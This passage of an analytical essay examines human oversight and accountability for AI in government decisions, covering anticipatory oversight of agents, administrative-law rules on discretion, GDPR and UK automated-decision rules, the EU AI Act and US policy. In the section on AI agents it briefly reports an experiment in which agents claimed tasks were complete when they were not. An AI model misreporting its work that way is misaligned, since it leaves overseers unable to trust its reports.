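Not everyone accepts that such gaps exist or matter. Veluwenkamp lists Daniel Tigard among the philosophers who deny that technology creates them, and Johannes Himmelreich among those who debate how to understand them. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) takes a more optimistic view of AI and challenges pessimists to show what the problem is.

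The best case for scepticism can start from one of Matthias's examples. A technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents. A sceptic can argue that every supposed gap is either an accident like this one or a case of ordinary fault at an earlier stage. Although nobody could have predicted that the benefits agency would wrongly suspend one particular woman, anyone who had read proper test results could have predicted that most of its suspensions would be wrong. Whoever went ahead regardless is to blame. If nobody could have known, nobody did wrong, so there is no culprit to look for.

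This argument is strong for a single unpredictable error but weaker for organisations, where a harm can be avoidable even though no individual could have avoided it. In the agency whose model is unreliable for farmers, the engineers could reasonably rely on officials to check, and the head of the agency on what the engineers had told her. Each has an excuse, but the agency could have prevented the harm if they had talked to each other. Calling the harm an accident hides a problem that people can fix. A sceptic may answer that somebody was at fault for not arranging the conversation. That is true if arranging it was somebody's job, and the tracing condition is meant to ensure that it is.

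Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reply that scepticism about blame does not close the other gaps. If private analysts chose the threshold and parliament cannot examine their work, citizens lack an explanation whether or not anyone deserves blame. Claimants could be paid from a compensation fund without anyone identifying a culprit, but parliament still would not know why the agency suspended them.

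Some of the disagreement comes from the term "responsibility gap". Veluwenkamp distinguishes cases in which no appropriate person is responsible from those in which someone is but nobody can find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful for a public body because better records may reveal who was responsible but cannot give anyone control they lacked at the time.

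### Rules for AI agents

An AI agent that pursues a goal through hundreds of small steps makes both tracking and review harder. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent answers her email and declines meetings. Each refusal is sensible, because the slot was taken or the request came late. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, which she would never have wanted. She might as well do the work herself if she has to approve every step, but if she only looks at the totals afterwards, she could miss the problem until the students have suffered.

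Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", which the leader exercises before the agent acts. She writes a "normative agenda" covering the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand the matter back to a person. The agenda puts her distal reasons, such as her commitment to her students, into a form the agent can track. She can still intervene while the agent is working, and afterwards she examines what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda.

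This kind of control depends on the technology. The agenda has to allow for reasons and exceptions, the leader has to be able to compare the agent's actions with the agenda, and her revisions have to reach the agent promptly. Existing agents have a discouraging record. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment with live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. They argue that organisations should postpone high-risk uses for which developers cannot yet meet these requirements.

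They combine the proposal with "strict moral answerability". The person who sets the agenda owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot owe an answer for a harm unless they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that the agenda-setter had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. She is open to blame only if her answer fails.

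If the leader wrote a sound agenda and the technology failed to follow it, the provider must also answer for the harm. Both can be fully answerable, because one party's responsibility need not reduce the other's. Someone would then owe an explanation even for what the sceptic calls a pure accident.

### Does this suit a public body?

Suppose a council uses an AI agent to handle applications for disabled parking permits. The agent requests medical records, writes to hospitals and drafts decisions. An official who checked each request for another letter would find it reasonable, but after three months, people with rare illnesses have waited longest and many of them have given up. An agenda could require the agent to pass any case older than thirty days to an official, and a monthly review could compare waiting times across illnesses.

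Public administration already works partly in this way. Officials act under rules that others wrote in advance, and department heads answer for conduct they knew nothing about. But Baum and colleagues developed their account for one person who supervises one or more agents. They acknowledge that it does not yet cover an institution in that role, or several people who share it, and a council usually involves both. Councillors set the policy, the head of permits writes the instructions and the supplier provides the defaults. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, so the council could name one person. However, she would not have chosen much of what is in the agenda. If the delays result from a savings target that councillors imposed, she could truthfully say that the decision was theirs, and applicants need a way to question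 the councillors.

Revising the agenda is also harder in government. The research leader can change her mind about student meetings on Friday and instruct her agent on Monday. If the head of permits decides to give hospital letters less weight, she may be changing the council's policy, which requires legal authority. Applicants should also be told of the change, since they will need different evidence. She also may not add her own standard to the agenda if it is stricter than the law allows.

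Answerability without fault gives applicants less than accountability as Bovens defines it, which requires that consequences be possible. Baum and colleagues leave compensation and remedies open, so an applicant might receive a sincere explanation and still have no permit. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can become a show of oversight that changes nothing. To show that its oversight has an effect, a council would have to point to cases in which an inspection led it to change what the agent does.

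The most serious difficulty is that inspection reveals a harmful pattern only after some people have suffered from it. The research leader can rearrange a meeting, but a family that has lost its home cannot easily get it back. A public body's agenda should therefore require the agent to stop before any step that is hard to reverse and let an official decide whether to take it.

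## The view that an official must be free to decide

An official who takes over a case from an AI agent can protect a family only if she is free to decide differently from the agent. Many administrative lawyers regard this freedom as the core of human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept tax fines that no official has seen, if the system responds to the right reasons and someone answers for it. The lawyers object that when a statute gives someone a choice, that person must make it, however well the software would have chosen.

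People who hold this view rely on rules that judges made for human decision-makers long before AI. Under these rules, the authority named in the statute must take the decision, it must consider each case on its facts, and its reasons must be its own.

### A power belongs to a named authority

Parliament gives a power to a particular minister, council or chief constable, whom it can later question about its use, and not to the firm that supplies their software. English judges therefore do not let an authority hand its decision to somebody else without legal permission. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect taken a decision that the law gave to the housing minister.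 A benefits official who suspends every claim with a score above 80 is in a similar position, because whoever chose 80 really made the decision.

The rule has a large exception because no minister could personally decide every case that arrives in his name. In *Carltona* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a food factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that officials could act for the minister. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that this is not delegation, because the official is the minister's "alter ego" and her decision is constitutionally his. This idea is hard to extend to software, which cannot explain its decisions to a minister or be dismissed.

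In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) doubts that the rule against delegation can do much to restrict the use of algorithms. Judges developed the rule for the government of the 1940s, and it has since become so permissive that officials can delegate a great deal. In a talk at the University of Cambridge, Butler also suggested that officials may sometimes be right to defer to a developer's expertise. That seems correct, since an official need not recalculate a pension by hand to make the decision her own. She gives up her power only when she lets someone else make a choice that the statute left to her.

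Parliament can also directly authorise a machine to decide. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows benefits decisions to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". English law therefore permits automated decisions, but requires a lawful basis for them.

### Listening to something new

Judges also stop authorities from fettering their discretion, which means binding it in advance. An authority may have a policy, but it must remain willing to make exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a minister could award grants for new equipment and had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against it because the ministry had considered its arguments before refusing. The court accepted firm policies as long as the authority listens to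 anyone with something new to say.

A language model can accurately summarise the argument in a letter like British Oxygen's, but the company still needs an official with the authority to depart from the policy.

The law firm Pinsent Masons gives an example of how software can fetter discretion, in which an authority that can choose among several outcomes starts asking its officials only to accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation. In the benefits agency with 5,000 flags, the rules might allow an official to keep paying while she asks for a payslip. If her screen offers only "suspend" and "reject flag", a designer has removed that option without anyone changing the rules. McCann (2023) argues similarly in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that an algorithm has no discretion itself, but may change the relationships between people and so reduce the discretion that the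 legislature gave to some of them.

Considering a case on its facts also means ignoring irrelevant facts. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams in England, an algorithm helped set students' A-level grades. Pinsent Masons points out that other students' past results cannot be relevant to the grade that one student's work deserves.

### Reasons that somebody has weighed

Bateman (2019) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* that public law assumes someone can give clear reasons for using a power, and that a human with political and social responsibility answers for its use. Bateman thinks that, until systems meet these standards, lawyers should doubt that officials' statutory powers can be automated.

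The obvious obstacle in 2019 was that systems were opaque. A newer problem is that generative AI can write good reasons for almost any decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses whether it is lawful and moral to make justification so easy for referees in the US state of Nevada. It treats thinking as a duty that an official cannot delegate. A referee who makes up her mind and then has a model put her reasons into clear prose is still giving her own reasons. But if she signs a draft without thinking about it, the letter lists considerations that nobody weighed, and the claimant cannot tell that this happened.

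*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) applies this point to asylum claims. It is a legal opinion that three barristers wrote for the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation. The Home Office has one AI tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches information about applicants' home countries. The barristers see no difficulty if an official uses the summary as an aid and also considers all the original material. But an official who relies on a summary that leaves out an account of torture has not considered the evidence, even if the software processed every word of it. The same tool can therefore lead to a lawful or an unlawful decision, depending on how the official uses it. From what they knew of the tools, the barristers did not think that officials were delegating their decisions or fettering their discretion.

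### When discretion calls for more control

Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, try to work out how much human control different decisions need. They accept full automation only where the law leaves little or no discretion and nobody can reasonably expect harm to individuals or groups. Elsewhere, AI should only advise, or at least a person should be in the loop. They call for more human control and discretion in complex decisions with these features:

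- Officials have to consider many facts, some of which are unstructured or impossible to list in advance.
- The system took its rules from past cases that did not include all of these facts.
- It is unclear which law applies.
- Officials have to balance competing values, rights or interests.

They also want people to watch for unrepresentative data and for systems that keep learning, which may treat two identical applicants differently because one applied a month later. One public body in their paper had to abandon a trial of AI for housing benefits because the legislation changed too often for the system to estimate people's income.

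The first two features are weaker reasons for requiring an official to decide than they were in 2021, since language models can read medical letters, emails and other unstructured documents. A lawyer who wants an official to decide only because software cannot read the file will lose that reason as software improves. The fourth feature is a more lasting reason. When a council weighs a disabled driver's need for a parking space against her neighbours' need for access, it makes a choice on the public's behalf, and improving the software does not give it the authority to make that choice.

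German law sets a similar limit. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority no discretion, either in what it decides or in how it assesses whether the statutory conditions are met. Under section 35a, an authority could automate a fixed penalty for late filing if a statute permitted it, but not a penalty that officials "may" waive, even if the software would decide better than they do when to waive it.

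German tax law has its own rule, which lets the tax office automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, such as the taxpayer having written something in a free-text field of the return. This makes good use of officials' time, because taxpayers can bring a human into the case by raising something the form did not anticipate.

Iorio (2026) reports in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* that Italian administrative judges require a human official to adopt the final measure, although a digital tool may assist. At first, automation seemed acceptable in Italy only for decisions that involved no discretion.

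All these rules depend on lawyers being able to tell where discretion lies. But even when a rule leaves no discretion on paper, the programmer who turns it into code may have to decide what counts as income or how to treat a missing address. Mitrou and colleagues cite scholars who warn that decision-support systems can hide discretion in this way.

### How law tests human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Since involving one human reviewer could be enough to exempt a decision from the article, the protection it gives depends largely on what the reviewer has to do.

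European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way of avoiding the article, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of a decision, and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

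The ruling concerned contracts, so applying it to public benefits requires further argument. But the same gap appears if a council buys fraud scores from a company and stops almost every payment the company flags. The Court did not say how strongly a decision-maker must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Officials who uphold 90% of flags regardless of merit surely rely on the score strongly enough, but officials who often disagree with it after reading the file probably do not.

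*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), tries to describe meaningful involvement in practical terms. It covers the reviewer, the technology, the working process and the organisation's governance. Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm did not, and to add factors they think relevant. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft gives the example of a payment that looks fraudulent because someone misplaced a comma, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. Similarly, an address field might be empty because the person's address is kept secret for her protection.

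AP also explains why a reviewer might not use her freedom to decide. In its example, an interviewer thinks that a job applicant lacks leadership, but an algorithm has given him a nine for it based on his cover letter. She may begin to doubt her own judgment because it is harder to explain than a number. In the draft, AP asks organisations to look at workload, routine, training and the order in which reviewers see information, but stresses that the draft is not a checklist. An agency can learn what to fix from it, but not exactly how much review is enough.

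The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which Parliament inserted through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, for instance about health or ethnicity.
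- Article 22C requires safeguards for significant automated decisions. People must be able to learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, among other things.

The safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a London local government body, describes the change as a relaxation, because public bodies can now fully automate important tasks in the public interest if they do not use the sensitive data. The new law moves protection from before the decision to after it. A claimant whose payment stops automatically can demand that a human review her case, but she may go without her rent money until that happens.

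### The duty to ask how good the advice is

An official who reads the file and can reject a recommendation may still have no idea how often the system is wrong. Data protection law says little about her problem once her involvement is meaningful. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older English rule fills the gap. (He is not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*.)

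The rule comes from *Tameside*, a case the House of Lords decided in 1976. The council of Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing their pupils before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with the comprehensives.

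Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary, in making the order, had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, and he lost the case.

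Huq applies the duty to the system as well as to the facts of each case. If an authority relies heavily on AI, it should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. In the benefits agency, the right question is whether the claimant is entitled to her money, which a flag does not establish. The agency should also find out how many of its flags are wrong, instead of relying on the supplier's accuracy figure.

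A court would not necessarily intervene if an official decided without inquiring further. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, judges held that it is mainly up to the authority how much to inquire. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, the authority breaks the law only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. This lenient test is known as the *Wednesbury* standard. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has the relevant information.

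Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority depends on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision. His approach is easier for a court to adopt, since it requires no new test. But a court using it would probably rule only against agencies that barely examined their system, and not against an agency that tested a mediocre system and decided it was good enough.

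Judges may expect officials to inquire more thoroughly when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case which suggests that the home secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants. The barristers who advised the Open Rights Group argue for a heightened duty in asylum cases too. They say the Home Office should measure how often its two tools are wrong, check whether the tools make decisions worse, test them for bias, compare them with alternatives and keep monitoring them. In the pilot, 9% of interview summaries were inaccurate. For the search tool, the Home Office seems only to have asked users how confident they were in its accuracy, and 5% were not confident. The barristers concluded from public information that the Home Office had apparently not inquired enough, but no court has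 ruled on this.

The *Tameside* duty also falls on the authority, which can meet it without giving its staff any freedom. An agency could test its system thoroughly and still give officials six minutes for each file. A claimant would then have to argue that the official fettered her discretion or ignored relevant evidence.

### Inconsistent officials and too many cases

An official who is free to decide is also free to be inconsistent or prejudiced. In *Big Data in Public Administration*, Paul Daly thinks automation could reduce the influence of fallible people with cognitive biases, and AP concedes that reviewers have their own biases.

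Software can also reproduce old prejudices. Mitrou and colleagues report that one public body found more errors in tax declarations from people with recently issued identity numbers, almost all of whom were immigrants. A model trained on those numbers would have rated immigrants as more likely to make errors. Policies like the one in *British Oxygen* can make officials more consistent without removing their discretion, and if legislators value uniformity above all else, they can replace discretion with a fixed rule.

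Still, these replies do not show that officials judge better than software. If tests found that officials judged worse, a defender of official freedom would have to prefer the worse decision because the right person made it. That preference is hard to accept when a question has a correct answer, as does the question of how far an applicant can walk. It is more plausible for moral judgments, because officials and the public may reasonably disagree about the answer.

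The number of cases is a more practical difficulty. If the benefits agency gave its officials half an hour for each of its 5,000 flags, they would need 2,500 hours instead of 500. Judges have relaxed the rules for such reasons. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of Functions* describes a case about conditions that the police had placed on a protester, Mr Haw. The court found an implied power to delegate, partly because so many demonstrations needed authorisation. A supporter of automation could ask why a large number of cases justifies handing decisions to a junior officer but not to a program.

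One answer is that the junior officer can listen, make an exception and explain it to her superiors. The legal scholar Anca-Monica Ardeleanu, whose work appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), finds that an algorithm cannot hold official authority because it has no legal standing. But she thinks it is getting harder to maintain that officials make the final decisions. She is right about an office that allows six minutes a file. An agency that cannot give its officials time to exercise real discretion in every case should flag fewer claims or ask the legislature for a rule it can lawfully automate, rather than claim that they are exercising it.

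### When a nominal human switches off the rules

The most awkward objection is that these laws can reward an agency for adding a reviewer who changes nothing. The table shows how adding a reviewer affects each rule.

| Rule | What it covers | What it demands | Effect of adding a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, Germany | Fully automated administrative decisions | Legal permission and no discretion | The decision is no longer fully automated |
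| Article 22, GDPR | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | An exception, with safeguards | The article ceases to apply if her involvement is meaningful |
| Articles 22A to 22D, UK | Much the same decisions | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | The safeguards cease to apply if her involvement is meaningful |
| *Tameside* duty, England | Decisions under statutory powers, with or without AI | Reasonable inquiries | None |

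The word "meaningful" is supposed to prevent abuse, but the agency is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet the test. It has a reason to decide that they do, because the safeguards then don't apply. A claimant who disagrees would need to know how long the official had her file open and how often the official's team rejects a flag. *SCHUFA* makes evasion harder in the EU, but British courts do not have to follow it, because the Court decided it after the United Kingdom had left.

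A better law would make protection depend less on this one question. Parliament could, for example, give people the right to make representations and contest the result whenever AI materially influences a significant decision, whether or not an official took part. Agencies would then gain nothing by adding a powerless reviewer. They would have to handle more complaints, although many benefits offices already have to offer appeals.

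Judges have had few chances to work out what "meaningful" requires. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) finds very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the United Kingdom over ten years, although automation is widespread in government. Some people may have had no grounds to complain, but others could not have known that they had any. In a freedom of information response used by the Open Rights Group's barristers, the Home Office said it would not tell asylum seekers when it used AI to summarise their interviews, because officials still had to review the full transcript.

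## The view that the institution must answer

A third view of human control is that the people who choose, buy and run a system should have to justify it before it is used and answer for its results, because they have most of the power over how many claimants wrongly lose their money. An official who has six minutes to review each flagged claim did not choose the system, the threshold for flagging claims or the time limit. A court that asks whether her involvement was "meaningful" is examining one of the people with the least power over those errors.

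### How discretion moved to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) studied two areas of Dutch government in which computers had gradually taken over decisions. The first was student grants, where officials originally judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

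The department's first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored data and printed letters. But each time the department automated a step, it had to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency's computer used the pictures to issue fixed fines.

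Bovens and Zouridis call the old offices street-level bureaucracies, where front-line staff deal with citizens directly and have a lot of discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle cases, but through a computer that does much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, staff design and maintain the software, and nobody handles individual cases except at help desks and in complaints.

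The discretion passed to lawyers and software designers, who now decided what vague terms in the law meant and which databases to connect. In the student grants system, they built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. That interpretation applied to every student, whereas an official who misread the rules would have got only her own files wrong.

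Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it applied to work such as nursing or policing. Language models have since made the argument relevant to less routine decisions. A designer who instructs a model to treat hospital letters more than a year old as weak evidence has made a policy for every applicant with an old letter.

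Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, applies a similar argument to AI agents that set their own intermediate goals. By the time an official reviews what such a system has done, other people have already decided what it should aim for and how it should weigh competing aims. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible results but not to those earlier choices. He thinks a government hands over its authority at procurement, so he argues that suppliers should have to show, before they win a contract, how the system will enforce limits on its goals, data and freedom to act alone, and when it will stop for review.

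### Two objections to case-by-case oversight

The most developed case for institutional responsibility comes from Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on human oversight and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the GDPR does.
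- Fourteen emphasise the discretion of the person who makes the decision. Ten of these concern American tools that estimate risks in criminal justice and child welfare.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. From the experiments and field studies he reviewed, he concluded that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make matters worse when they overrule it. He also objects that agencies typically buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction.

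His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consult the scores when sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any sentence, and that a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some. In his view, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough and whether it belonged in sentencing at all.

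The second objection would still apply even if reviewers became much better at their job. A perfect reviewer could correct every false match by a police facial recognition system, but somebody would still have to decide whether the police should be scanning faces. But Green's evidence that oversight policies make agencies less careful is weaker. He shows that agencies and suppliers use oversight as a defence, but not that agencies would have bought fewer algorithmic systems without it. For example, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

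In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) build on Green's critique. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. They advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

### The moral crumple zone

An agency that presents its reviewer as the safeguard can also blame her when something goes wrong. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

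One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's designers had left out the indicator, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

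Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and his commander. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had introduced it despite public opposition.

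The Detroit detective had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because he could have looked for other evidence before the arrest. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better and that staff should not be completely immune from blame. The blame was unfair because it stopped with the officers and did not reach the institution.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give cancer patients massive overdoses. Its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered when one had. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Blame is more likely to reach the right people if investigators have time and good records before the public settles on a culprit.

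Litigation can instead place responsibility on an individual. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue and often not the most culpable. In government, claimants usually sue the authority instead of the official, but an internal disciplinary process can still hold only the official responsible.

### Proof before use

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, and then to get approval from the public or an elected body, before using it for important decisions. He does not want agencies to remove their reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

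The agency would first check whether the law should ban the use outright. Green thinks it should ban police facial recognition and predictive policing, though many police forces would disagree. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm must have passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness, and its code, data and development must be open to examination. Decisions with higher stakes require a higher standard. The examples in the table are invented.

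| Need for discretion | Trustworthy algorithm? | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Mainly people, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Finding duplicate claims with an untested tool |
| Low | Yes | Mainly or only the algorithm | Fixed penalties for late tax returns |
| High | No | People alone | Taking a child into care, where the only tool is an untested risk score |
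| High | Yes | Mainly people, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Waiving a penalty for a "reasonable excuse", with a tested tool that finds relevant documents |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the staff who will use the system, and monitoring them afterwards. For example, the benefits agency with 5,000 flags could have given its officials 200 flagged claims that investigators had already checked in full. Of these, 60 would contain serious errors and 140 would not. Officials who uphold 90% of flags regardless of merit would uphold 54 of the 60 and 126 of the 140. Seven in ten of the flags they upheld would be wrong, the same share as before the review. The agency would have learned, before anyone lost their rent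 money, that the safeguard did not work.

Green models the second stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council then discusses it in a public meeting and votes. National agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded, as US agencies already do when they make regulations.

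### How EU law divides the duties

Several governments already place duties on institutions, though none of the rules below goes as far as Green's proposal. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to uses it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*, these include certain uses of AI that determine access to essential public services. Three of its articles divide the work of human oversight:

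- Article 14 covers the supplier, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. It must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend it if it may be dangerous.
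- Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe how they will use it, who may suffer harm and how, what the human oversight will be, and how people can complain. They then report the results to a supervisory authority.

At the benefits agency, the supplier would have to answer for a screen that shows only a red mark, and managers would have to answer for giving officials too little training or authority. The agency would have to consider in advance what happens to a family whose payment stops by mistake. However, Article 27 requires it to describe its oversight, not to prove that the oversight works. An agency could write that "trained officials review every flag" without running a test like the one with 200 claims. No elected body has to approve the assessment either.

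These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through amendments called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that show suppliers how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Commission has also asked for comments on a draft questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

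Article 6 of the Act also exempts a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Suppliers make this assessment themselves, but they cannot exempt a system that profiles people.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making combines institutional duties with a human decision. In the 2021 version, which Green surveyed, the official in charge of a programme completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, people must be able to intervene during the process and a human must make the final decision. The head of the department must also approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth. Someone senior has therefore formally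 endorsed the system before it affects anyone. But the official who completes the questionnaire also runs the programme that would use the system. Green counts the directive among the policies that rely on human discretion without evidence that this discretion protects people.

In the United States, the main rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. An agency with a "high-impact" system has to assess the system's effects on privacy and civil rights, train the staff who use it, let people appeal and give the public a way to comment. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, notes that the memorandum largely carried over protections from the Biden administration, but that an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. An agency can also avoid the protections by deciding that the system's output is not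 a "principal basis" for anything that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

### The dispute over Homeland Security

Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward who was writing in a personal capacity, accuses the Department of Homeland Security of using this test to avoid the safeguards. The department's inventory includes several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, but the department says they are not, because it does not fully rely on their output when it makes decisions or takes action.

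One example is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. It monitors the border with cameras, assesses whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. In a passage that Froude quotes, the department argues that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" of a kind it has learned to recognise. On that account, the tower shows agents where to look, and the agents decide how to respond to what they find.

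Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Even an encounter that does not end in arrest can affect a migrant's rights or safety. She also argues more generally that a person who has seen an AI system's output cannot unsee it, so anything they do next is partly a result of it.

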